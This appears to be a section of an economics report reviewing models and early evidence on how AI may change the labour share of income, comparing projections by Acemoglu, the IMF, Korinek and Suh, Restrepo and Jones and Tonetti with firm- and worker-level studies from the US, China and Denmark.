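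Their second version replaces the assumed shift with a decision by firms. A person takes the same time on a task however complex it is, while more complex tasks require more capital, so firms use capital for simple tasks and people for complex ones. A firm can also pay to adopt AI, which reduces the capital that a task requires. Adoption is worth the cost only for tasks of intermediate complexity, because ordinary machines already do the simplest tasks cheaply and people would remain cheaper for the most complex ones even with AI. This range widens as the wage rises, because a firm saves more by replacing an expensive worker.

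AI mostly affects well-paid work. About 60 per cent of British workers at the 90th percentile of income are in exposed occupations, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th. Rockall and colleagues therefore find much more adoption when firms in their model can choose how much AI to adopt. The capital share rises by 10.2 points and output by 20.7 per cent, while the average wage falls by 0.5 per cent. The model assumes that the cost of adopting AI will fall by 80 per cent by 2048, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots did between 1980 and 2014. The 10.2-point rise depends heavily on this assumption.

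If the change is spread evenly over 34 years, the labour share falls by 1.6 points a decade in one version and 3.0 in the other, close to the 2.3 points implied by Acemoglu's inputs under full automation. The model compares only the start and the end, so it cannot show how much of the change would come in the first ten years. Like Acemoglu, Rockall and colleagues leave out new occupations, and they note that this may understate the benefits to workers.

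They also test a 15 per cent tax on capital, with the revenue shared equally among all households. In the version where firms choose, the tax lowers the capital share by only 1.6 points and output by 26.9 per cent, which is more than AI had added. Output falls this much because the tax discourages the use of all capital, including machines unrelated to AI.

### Projections that stop at growth

The best-known projections cover economic growth but not the labour share. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise world GDP by 7 per cent, or about 7 trillion dollars. McKinsey forecast in the same year that AI and other automation together could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to annual growth in advanced economies.

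Official projections are closer to Acemoglu's than to these. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares ten-year economic forecasts for Congress, expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI. It estimates that AI will make output 1 per cent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been, as Fortune (2026) reported. Acemoglu's estimates for GDP range from 0.93 to 1.56 per cent. The CBO's figure also measures a gain in output, not how much of that gain would reach workers.

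Newer projections often keep Acemoglu's formula and change its inputs. A blog post, *AI Economics* (2026), compares his inputs with those behind an estimate that Anthropic published in January 2026. Both projections treat about a fifth of the US wage bill as exposed, so their disagreement comes from the later steps. Anthropic used the speed-ups it observed in conversations with Claude, where tasks took between a ninth and a twelfth of the usual time. It also left out the question of whether using AI is worth the cost, reasoning that people who use it have already decided that it is. It estimated an extra 1.8 percentage points of annual productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for tasks where Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job.

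*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar method. It reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and extends the measured trend in AI's effect on productivity ten years ahead. It then multiplies 19.9 per cent of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1 per cent and a labour share of 57 per cent, for a gain of about 20 per cent. But the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the 175.1 per cent must be a rise in output per hour. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64 per cent less time for each unit, and using that saving reduces the gain to about 7 per cent. The calculation also omits Acemoglu's 23 per cent, so it assumes that firms will use AI for every exposed task.

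Another IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), estimates that the time people already save with AI, valued at the cost of labour, is worth 2.7 trillion dollars a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. That is about five times the productivity gain Acemoglu projects for a whole decade, but saved time becomes output only if people use it to produce something. Valuing the time at the cost of labour also does not show who benefits.

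The table sets the projections side by side. The last three rows hold only headline growth figures, without the inputs behind them.

| Projection | Period | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Productivity or output gain | Change in labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, main estimate | 10 years, US | 4.6% of pay | 27% of labour cost | Total factor productivity +0.66% | −0.31 points |
| Acemoglu, with hard tasks | 10 years, US | 4.6% of pay | 27% for easy tasks, 7% for hard | Total factor productivity +0.53% | −0.36 points, from the wage and GDP figures |
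| Rockall and colleagues, shift assumed | 2014–2048, UK | 5.5% of output | 30% | Total factor productivity +1.4%, output +10.6% | −5.5 points |
| Rockall and colleagues, firms choose | 2014–2048, UK | 10.2% of output | Depends on an 80% fall in the cost of adopting AI | Total factor productivity +1.7%, output +20.7% | −10.2 points |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 10 years | 19.9% of tasks | Output per hour +175.1% | About +20% | Growth only |
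| Anthropic, as given in *AI Economics* | Yearly rate | 18–20% of pay | Tasks 9 to 12 times faster | +1.8 points a year, or 0.7–1.2 adjusted | Growth only |
| CBO | To 2036, US | | | Output +1% | Growth only |
| Goldman Sachs | 10 years, US | | | +1.5 points a year | Growth only |
| McKinsey, with other automation | 10 years, advanced economies | | | +1.5 to 3.4 points a year | Growth only |

### Why growth does not give the labour share

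More growth from AI does not necessarily mean a larger fall in the labour share, so the last column cannot be filled in from growth forecasts alone. Under Hulten's theorem, the productivity gain is the affected tasks' share of costs multiplied by the saving on them, so AI could raise productivity by 3 per cent in several ways. It might take over tasks worth 10 per cent of all costs and save 30 per cent on each, take over tasks worth 5 per cent and save 60 per cent, or make people better at work they go on doing. If every task keeps its share of spending, the labour share falls by 10 points in the first case, by 5 in the second and not at all in the third. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, also concludes from the theory of automation that productivity gains need not bring proportional changes in the shares of labour and capital.

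In the IMF model, two scenarios can differ in output but have the same division of income between capital and labour. In one variant, Rockall and colleagues let AI also make workers more productive, by different amounts in different occupations. Output then rises by 12.2 per cent instead of 10.6, and the average wage by 1.6 per cent instead of 0.2, but the capital share rises by 5.5 points in both cases.

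A projection with less growth can also have a larger fall in the labour share, as in Acemoglu's two versions. So-so automation of a great many tasks would likewise bring little growth and a large fall.

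## The labour share if AI can do most work

Acemoglu's ten-year projection, in which AI takes over tasks that earn 4.6 per cent of US pay, does not extend to AI that can do most work, because Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes and the wage estimates assume that displaced workers have other tasks to move to. If AI takes over nine-tenths of all tasks, people have to compete for the rest, and their income depends on how much buyers will pay for that work.

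Economists now model this case because AI has improved quickly and many of its developers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) also considers this case. He lists a "jobless boom" as one of three scenarios but gives no figures for the labour share.

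In most of the models below, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, so as automated tasks become cheaper, buyers spend a larger share of their money on the tasks that still need people.

### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computing power they require. As computing improves, capital becomes able to do more complex tasks, and one unit of capital then does the same work as one worker. In their simulations, people start with 39 per cent of tasks to themselves, 4.6 units of capital per worker and 66 per cent of income. With σ at 0.5, their production function implies:

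labour income ÷ capital income = capital per worker × (human-only tasks ÷ automated tasks)²

The table applies this to an economy where human-only tasks have shrunk to 20 per cent or less.

| Human-only tasks | Capital per worker | Labour share | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 4.6 | 66% | 100 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 22% | 44 |
| 20% | 30.6 | 66% | 384 |
| 20% | 46 | 74% | 490 |
| 18% or less | 4.6 | 18% | 36 |

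In the second row, automation has advanced faster than investment, and wages fall by more than half. In the third, capital has grown nearly sevenfold, which makes human work scarce enough to restore the old labour share. In the last row, wages reach their floor. Once capital can do 82 per cent of tasks, so many workers compete for the rest that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Wages can therefore collapse while people are still needed for almost a fifth of all tasks.

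Korinek and Suh simulate four paths.

| Scenario | What becomes automatable | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Human-only tasks shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
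| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left to people | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years are assumptions based on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess, in May 2023, of when AGI might arrive. Under business as usual, the model's equations give a fall in the labour share of roughly 2 points in the first decade, similar to the recent US decline.

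Output in the model grows by 18 per cent a year after full automation, but this depends on households coming to invest an extreme 56 per cent of output because capital earns such high returns. If they invested a fifth, new capital would barely exceed the 10 per cent of existing capital that wears out each year, and growth would fade. After full automation, the labour share is 1 ÷ (1 + capital per worker). Starting from 4.6 units of capital per worker, it would fall from 18 per cent to 15 per cent in ten years at the lower investment rate, and to less than 3 per cent at the higher one.

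If human-only tasks never run out, the long-run result depends on how fast they shrink. With these parameters, wages and output grow together if the tasks shrink by less than 9 per cent a year, and workers keep a stable share of income. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages keep rising, but more slowly than output. Above 18 per cent, wages fall to the floor and stay there. Korinek and Suh state that the labour share goes to 100 per cent in the middle band, but their own growth rates imply that it goes to zero. For example, if human-only tasks shrink by 12 per cent a year, wages grow by 12 per cent and output by 18 per cent.

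Several extensions change the outlook for wages more than for the labour share. If AI also automates research, technology improves faster and wages can rise without limit, though the labour share still falls. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, capital cannot grow for ever, and wages peak after about ten years and reach the floor after 25, even under business as usual. A society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people. Korinek and Suh calculate that wages grow fastest if governments let human-only tasks shrink by no more than 9 per cent a year, but by their formula the labour share still goes to zero under that limit. In the 20-year scenario the limit would take effect in year 14, and the economy would eventually forgo almost all the output it could have had.

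### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines only where the economy ends up. He assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or maintaining infrastructure, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Growth does not depend on expanding supplementary work, which might include live performance, hospitality or customer support. As computing becomes abundant, AI does all the bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work.

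Either way, the cost of the computing that could replace a worker limits the worker's wage. Suppose AI needs 50 dollars' worth of computing to do an hour of a nurse's most demanding work. If AI and nurses both do that work, nurses earn 50 dollars an hour, because each hour of their time frees that much computing for other uses. If hospitals leave the work entirely to nurses, nurses must cost less than 50 dollars an hour. Once no bottleneck remains, the price of computing becomes constant, so the wage stops growing while output keeps growing with the supply of computing. The labour share then falls towards zero, even though everybody may still have a job.

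Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because a group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they did before. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the starting points differ. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing or other capital, so workers have no machines to lose. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage floor of 36 is exactly what workers would earn without any capital. The guarantee therefore holds in both models, but it allows a 64 per cent pay cut from today's level. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails for wages alone if production needs other scarce resources.

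The chapter gives no dates, but its figures allow a rough calculation. It puts the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that of all computers at about 10²¹, an estimate from 2023. In the end state, the labour share cannot exceed human brains' share of total computing power. The brains of 3 billion workers have 3,000 to 3 million times the capacity of the 2023 computers. For the limit to fall to 10 per cent, computer capacity would have to grow between 27,000-fold and 27 million-fold. That would take 25 to 42 years at 50 per cent a year, roughly the pace since 2007, or 15 to 25 years if capacity doubled every year. Doubling is plausible, since Yango cites an estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. The limit would fall to 10 per cent sooner if AI can do a job with less computing than a brain uses,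 and later if it needs more.

The path there depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough automates a whole kind of work at once. People whose last remaining task is automated see their pay drop abruptly, while those whose skills are still irreplaceable temporarily earn large premiums. One host of the economics podcast Empiricrafting considers such paths more important than the end state and expects human work to keep the labour share above zero for centuries.

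### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reaches a more favourable result for workers by concentrating on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It sets σ at 0.3, which makes every task a "weak link", so the scarcest task limits output even when everything else is unlimited. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people must still decide which matrix to invert.

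The historical record supports part of this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital did 33 per cent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, yet its share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. Machines became so much cheaper that spending on automated tasks grew far less than the number of those tasks. The task counts are uncertain because they come from asking ChatGPT to list tasks and date their automation. If automation was really half as fast, the estimated gap between machine and human productivity growth falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

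Suppose AI supplies unlimited cognitive work for free. Jones and Tonetti assume that this work earns a third of GDP, half of what labour receives. Output then rises by less than a fifth, because weak links in the other two-thirds of the economy limit it. Cognitive workers now earn nothing, so all income goes to the remaining workers and the owners of other capital, who used to receive a third of GDP each. The labour share falls from 67 to 50 per cent. Pay in the remaining jobs rises by nearly 80 per cent, but total labour income falls by about 11 per cent. If the displaced cognitive workers compete for the remaining jobs before other capital has grown to match the larger supply of workers, the labour share falls further.

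The result is sensitive to σ. Output rises by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. In this economy, the long-run labour share depends entirely on the last few tasks.

| The last tasks | Long-run labour share | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
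| Human-only tasks dwindle but never vanish | About 64% | Speeds up slowly |
| Capital eventually does everything | 0% | Explodes |

If AI makes cognitive work almost free, the labour share could approach 100 per cent. For example, if machines do 97 per cent of tasks at almost no cost, nearly all spending goes to the 3 per cent that people still do.

The stable 64 per cent in the middle row comes from a formula for how quickly tasks get harder to automate, which Jones and Tonetti fitted to the years since 1950. The formula assumes that the last fifth of tasks will resist automation in the same pattern as the earlier ones. With their published parameters, it gives a labour share of about 59 per cent, not 64, and the draft carries a warning that its numbers may change.

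In these simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be at constant growth. The three cases look the same for about 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

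Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), quotes a version of the fast case in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but expects at least 30 per cent, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

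### What divides the models

Restrepo and Jones reach opposite conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about whether capital can do every task. When Jones and Tonetti let it do so, the labour share goes to zero, as it does in Restrepo's model. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves a similar result for an economy where data raise capital's productivity at every task without limit. If people keep some necessary task, the labour share can survive almost any amount of automation of other tasks.

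The tasks left to people can support the labour share only if they are necessary, not just ones people happen to keep. Jones and Tonetti's suggested examples are calming an elderly patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Restrepo in effect replies that enough computing can make up for any shortcoming of the machine. Some patients will prefer a human therapist, but if an AI that is always available and never tires is good enough for most, its cost limits what human therapists can charge. Past automation cannot show whether AI will leave any necessary work to people, because it always left some.

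Capital also has to grow fast enough to keep the labour share from falling. In Korinek and Suh's model, the share holds steady if human-only tasks shrink at (1 − σ) times the growth rate of capital per worker, with better machines counted as more capital. If capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year, human-only tasks can shrink by 1 per cent a year when σ is 0.5 and by 1.4 per cent when σ is 0.3. If human-only tasks are on course to disappear altogether, their rate of decline eventually exceeds any growth rate of capital.

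More capital therefore raises labour's share as long as people do some task that the economy cannot do without, because it makes their work scarcer and better paid relative to machines. Once all such tasks are automated, more capital substitutes directly for human work and lowers labour's share.

New work could also support the labour share, but these models allow for little of it. Korinek and Suh define tasks so narrowly that a new job is just a new combination of existing tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, reads, evaluates and rewrites, as people did long before generative AI. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing a fixed set of tasks. If AI can do all the tasks that make up a new job, it can do the job too.

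### Simulations with new tasks

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds a labour share of about 40 per cent without new tasks and 60 per cent when new tasks fully offset automation. These shares are surprisingly high for an economy in which capital's share of tasks rises from 50 per cent to 95 per cent in routine work and 99 per cent in cognitive work. The main reason is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour within each kind of work is 0.6, so the few tasks left to people stay expensive. The simulation also assumes that AI companies collect a quarter of the value added in cognitive work as profit on their models.

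The paper's preferred setting for new tasks is halfway between no offset and a full offset, based on US experience since 1987. It is doubtful that this experience applies to an AI that can do 99 per cent of cognitive tasks, for the reason Korinek and Suh give. The simulation runs for 600 periods, with robots spreading from period 60 and AI from period 110. These dates are arbitrary, so the 40 and 60 per cent figures describe a distant steady state, not a particular decade.

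An intermediate case is closer to the time horizon of most policy. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the automation of a further 1, 5 or 10 percentage points of private-sector tasks in the European Union. In the largest case, the EU labour share falls by 8 to 10 points, depending on how governments adjust public services. The paper puts the past decline at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, so a 10-point fall would equal 50 to 100 years of it. The scenarios have no dates, and a fall of that size could happen within a decade only if automation ran at five to ten times its past pace and no new work offset it.

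## Evidence since 2022 from exposed industries, firms and workers

Every projection of AI's effect on the labour share depends on a guess about how many tasks firms will use it for. Data since ChatGPT's release could begin to replace those guesses, but only if researchers measure both pay and value added, because the labour share falls when value added grows faster than total pay. Suppose total pay rises by 5 per cent in an industry with a labour share of 60 per cent. The share rises to 61.8 per cent if value added grows by 2 per cent, but falls to 57.3 per cent if value added grows by 10 per cent.

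Most studies of generative AI and work measure jobs or wages, some using the payroll records of millions of people. Drawing conclusions about the labour share from these studies requires an assumption about output. Few studies measure both pay and output. One of these finds that AI lowers the labour share in American industries, while another finds that AI raises it in Chinese companies.

### Pay and output in American industries

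Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used records covering more than 95 per cent of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They scored each industry in each state by how exposed its occupations were to AI before the pandemic. Oil companies in Texas, for example, employ a different mix of programmers and bid writers from those in Oklahoma, so the same industry can have a high score in one state and a low score in another. They then traced how output, jobs and pay diverged, after removing the effects of anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year.

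In ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston give results for one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the gap between an average industry and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others. By 2024 output was about 10 per cent higher, employment 3.9 per cent higher and the total wage bill 4.8 per cent higher. Output per worker was therefore about 6 per cent higher and pay per worker about 1 per cent higher.

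Makridis and Johnston calculate that workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output and owners received the other 71. They assume that workers start with 60 per cent of output, or 60 dollars of every 100. When output rises by 10 dollars, pay rises by 4.8 per cent of that 60, or 2.88 dollars.

They also write that one standard deviation more exposure lowers the labour share by five percentage points, but their figures imply about three. Workers now receive 62.88 of 110 dollars, or 57.2 per cent, down 2.8 points from 60 per cent. Five is roughly the gap between the two growth rates, and also roughly the fall as a percentage of the old share (4.7 per cent).

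The size of the fall also depends on whether output rose by 10 per cent or by 7 per cent, the figure in the working paper's abstract. The starting share matters less, although 60 per cent is probably too high because a wage bill normally leaves out employers' contributions to pensions and insurance. The table shows the effect of each change, with growth in the wage bill held at 4.8 per cent.

| Growth in output | Starting labour share | Labour's part of each extra dollar | New labour share | Fall |
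|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 29 cents | 57.2% | 2.8 points |
| 7% | 60% | 41 cents | 58.8% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 50% | 24 cents | 47.6% | 2.4 points |

Lowering the output estimate by 3 percentage points more than halves the estimated fall in the labour share. The change in the share is the difference between two estimates, each with its own margin of error, so it is less certain than either. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the share would rise only if output grew by less than 4.8 per cent.

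Prices are another complication, because the labour share compares pay with the money that firms take in, while Johnston and Makridis measure output in constant prices. If AI makes an industry's products cheaper, its real output can grow much faster than its income. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, Highfill and Samuels (2026) find that industries using more AI charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. In the first row of the table, a price fall of 4.7 per cent would leave the labour share unchanged. However, an industry's nationwide price changes drop out when researchers compare the same industry in different states, so this problem is probably smaller than it first appears.

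Because the estimate comes from comparing states, it also leaves out any effect of AI that all states share. If Texan firms grew by taking customers from less exposed firms in Oklahoma, the estimate would show a gain even though national output had not changed. Johnston and Makridis also did not study the movement of jobs between industries. Their result is evidence that more exposed industries pass on less of their growth to workers, but multiplying it by average exposure would not give AI's effect on the US labour share.

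### Why the effects begin in 2021

In these data, output and employment in exposed industries began to pull ahead in 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT's release. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to tools firms could already buy, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers, Jasper for marketing text and Microsoft's applications built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. They add that venture capital investment in AI start-ups rose 139 per cent in 2021.

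Few companies used these tools, though. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compiles Census Bureau surveys in which the share of private companies using AI, including those that had only tested it, was 3.4 per cent in 2018, 5.2 per cent in 2022 and 4.4 per cent in 2023. If one company in twenty used AI, those companies would have had to grow by an extra 20 per cent to raise their industry's output by 1 per cent, unless they were much larger than average. They may well have been, since large firms tend to adopt new software first, but the early effect still looks too big for AI to explain.

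The pandemic is a more likely cause of much of the gap in 2021. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which people could do from home, and demand for software and online services had surged. Johnston and Makridis control for national changes in each industry and for statewide changes, but they cannot control for a faster recovery in the parts of an industry that employ more office staff. If such a recovery widened the gap in 2021, it also explains some of the gap they measure in 2024. Counting only the widening after 2022 would give a better estimate of generative AI's effect.

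Whatever caused these changes, wages responded in 2022, a year after output and employment. If pay regularly lags behind output, the labour share will fall when an industry starts to grow faster and recover part of the loss later. Makridis and Johnston leave open whether firms are keeping gains only until competitors catch up, and their data end too early to settle the question.

Two further studies measure AI use instead of exposure. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, asked whether industries whose workers reported frequent AI use in 2025 and early 2026 had done better between 2016 and 2024. Real output grew faster in those industries after 2020, and employment may have too, although that estimate is imprecise. But the difference in output disappeared when they used employers' reports of AI use, which are available by industry but not by state.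 They call the results descriptive. They measured AI use after the growth had happened, so it is quite possible that growing industries simply had more money to spend on AI.

Highfill and Samuels used the industry accounts to compare the quarter of sectors that used AI most with the rest, before and after AI became widespread. In their main analysis, productivity grew faster after 2021 in the sectors that used AI most, and those sectors used fewer inputs for their output. Most of the results weakened with a different starting date, though AI still appeared to save labour. Using less labour per unit of output lowers the labour share unless higher hourly pay or lower prices offset it, and their paper on prices suggests that prices did fall.

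Their evidence has two other weaknesses. The main version covers only two years after the change, 2022 and 2023. The sectors that used AI most include real estate, where the labour share is very low, so the group's average labour share would depend heavily on rents and house prices.

### Chinese listed companies

Zhu, Chen and Zhang, in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, find the opposite relationship among companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2008 and 2022. They counted how often the management discussion section of each annual report used any of 221 AI-related terms, then took the logarithm of that count plus one. They compared each company with its own past, using 34,105 annual observations, and found that companies paid a larger share of their revenue to employees in years when they wrote more about AI.

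The headline figure greatly overstates the effect. Zhu and colleagues state that a 10-percentage-point rise in AI intensity raises the labour share by 2.3 points, or 17 per cent of its average. They calculated this by multiplying their estimate, 0.0023, by ten. But 0.0023 is the change in the share when the logarithm of the number of AI terms in the report rises by one unit. A ten-unit rise would mean about 22,000 times as many terms, and the highest score in the sample is 4.5. A rise of one standard deviation, 1.2 units, corresponds to an increase of about 0.3 points in the labour share, or 2 per cent of its average.

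That average is only 13.2 per cent because Zhu and colleagues divide pay by revenue, most of which goes to suppliers. The ratio can rise just because a company does work itself that it used to buy in. They therefore repeated the analysis with pay divided by value added, the usual definition of the labour share. One standard deviation more AI is then associated with a labour share about 0.5 percentage points higher, so the choice of denominator does not explain the result.

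A more serious problem is that the regression holds constant each company's profit margin and return on assets. If AI lets a company cut costs and keep the savings, its profit margin rises and its labour share falls. Comparing companies at equal profit margins excludes this effect, which is the main way AI would move income from workers to owners. A small positive estimate is therefore poor evidence that AI raises the labour share overall.

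The study is better evidence of what companies do when they build or install AI. For each one-unit increase on the scale, technical and research staff grow by nearly 7 per cent and total employment by nearly 2 per cent. The number of staff in production, sales and finance hardly changes. Companies pay the new technical and research staff immediately, while any savings in other work come later. When Zhu and colleagues leave out software and information technology companies, the estimate falls by about a third.

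Another estimate, intended to isolate the effect of AI, uses only the variation in AI predicted by two outside factors. These are the amount of AI in nearby firms in the same industry and whether the city was a treaty port, open to foreign trade, in the nineteenth century. This estimate is eleven times as large as the main one, with a wide margin of error. Former treaty ports include some of China's richest cities, which differ from other places in many ways that affect pay, so the larger figure probably reflects more than AI.

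| | Johnston and Makridis | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | The same industry in different US states | Each listed Chinese company with its own past |
| Years | 2017–2024 | 2008–2022 |
| Measure of AI | Exposure of the occupations employed before the pandemic | AI terms in annual reports |
| Pay divided by | Output of the industry | Revenue of the company, or its value added |
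| Labour share per standard deviation more AI | 1.2 to 2.8 points lower | 0.3 points higher, or 0.5 with value added |

The two studies could both be right, because they cover different technologies. The Chinese study's data end a month after ChatGPT's release, and its list of AI terms includes fingerprint recognition, virtual reality and graphics chips. Zhu and colleagues also find higher labour shares when they measure AI by patents, whereas Minniti and colleagues find lower labour shares in European regions with more AI patents. So the kind of AI measure does not explain why the results have opposite signs.

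An industry's labour share can also fall even when the share rises in every company. Suppose an industry consists of two companies with equal value added, which pay 70 and 40 per cent of it to workers, so the industry's labour share is 55 per cent. AI raises both companies' shares by one percentage point, but the second company grows until it produces three-quarters of the industry's value added. The industry's share is then 0.25 × 71 + 0.75 × 41, or 48.5 per cent. Researchers who compare each company with its own past will find the one-point rise but miss the industry's 6.5-point fall.

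### When jobs hold up and the share falls

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured which tasks in US firms were exposed to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Demand for labour fell in the more exposed tasks, but firms that used AI also grew and hired more people for other work, which offset much of the loss.

This offset protects jobs more than it protects the labour share. If AI raises a firm's value added by 5 per cent while employment and pay stay the same, a labour share of 60 per cent falls to 57.1 per cent. Findings that AI has not reduced employment are therefore compatible with a falling labour share.

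Firms' spending on AI can also temporarily raise the measured labour share. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American executives and found that most firms had adopted AI, but only shallowly and mainly through subscriptions. A subscription is a purchase from another firm, so it reduces the buyer's value added. If a firm with 100 dollars of value added pays workers 60 dollars and then spends 2 dollars on AI that has not yet saved it anything, the cost comes entirely out of profit and the labour share rises from 60 per cent to 60 ÷ 98, or 61.2 per cent.

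The executives expected AI to reduce overall employment slightly in the near term. Large companies planned more cuts to routine clerical work, while smaller ones planned more technical hiring. The executives attributed their productivity gains mainly to new products and higher demand. If they are right, output is growing faster than costs are falling, and the effect on the labour share depends on how much of the extra revenue goes to employees.

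### Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were already common at work and most employers encouraged them, but their use had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time. In a second round of the research, chatbot use was almost universal in workplaces that supported it, but it still had no measurable effect on earnings.

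The effect on the labour share depends on what people did with the saved time. If they used it all to produce 3 per cent more for the same pay, a labour share of 60 per cent in that work would fall to 58.3 per cent. If they took longer breaks or spent the time on tasks that added nothing to output, the share would not change. The records include pay and hours but not the value of what these workers produced, so the Danish result does not show which happened.

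Makridis and Johnston give two reasons why Humlum and Vestergaard's results differ from their own. First, Humlum and Vestergaard compare chatbot users with similar workers who do not use chatbots, so they miss changes that affect a whole occupation or region, such as new firms moving in. Second, collective agreements set pay for about 82 per cent of Danish workers, against about 12 per cent in the United States, so Danish pay responds more slowly. Such agreements could make the fall in the labour share larger or smaller. They protect the share if they prevent pay from falling when AI replaces people, but lower it if they slow pay rises when AI makes people more productive.

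### Young workers in the United States and France

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known American evidence. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees up to June 2026, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

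Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Firms have hired fewer young people for exposed work but have not dismissed more of them. Base pay has not diverged either.

On these figures, the missing jobs could have lowered a labour share of 60 per cent by at most about 0.6 points. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. The affected jobs were therefore at most 5.7 per cent of the total, and a 19 per cent shortfall in them amounts to about 1 per cent of all jobs. Young people earn less than average, so the missing pay is less than 1 per cent of the wage bill. The 0.6-point limit assumes that output was unaffected and that none of these young people found other work. In practice some took less exposed jobs, which makes the loss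 smaller.

The limit covers only the effect of the missing jobs. If AI also lets the remaining staff produce more for the same pay, the labour share falls further, and payroll data cannot show that.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and do not claim a causal estimate. Comparing only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, they find that young people's employment fell by about 18 per cent in the most exposed relative to the least exposed. The figure drops to 9 per cent when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. It drops to 8 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, when they also control for interest rates and remote work. But AI may affect graduates most because it is good at knowledge that people learn from books, in which case controlling for education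 removes part of AI's effect.

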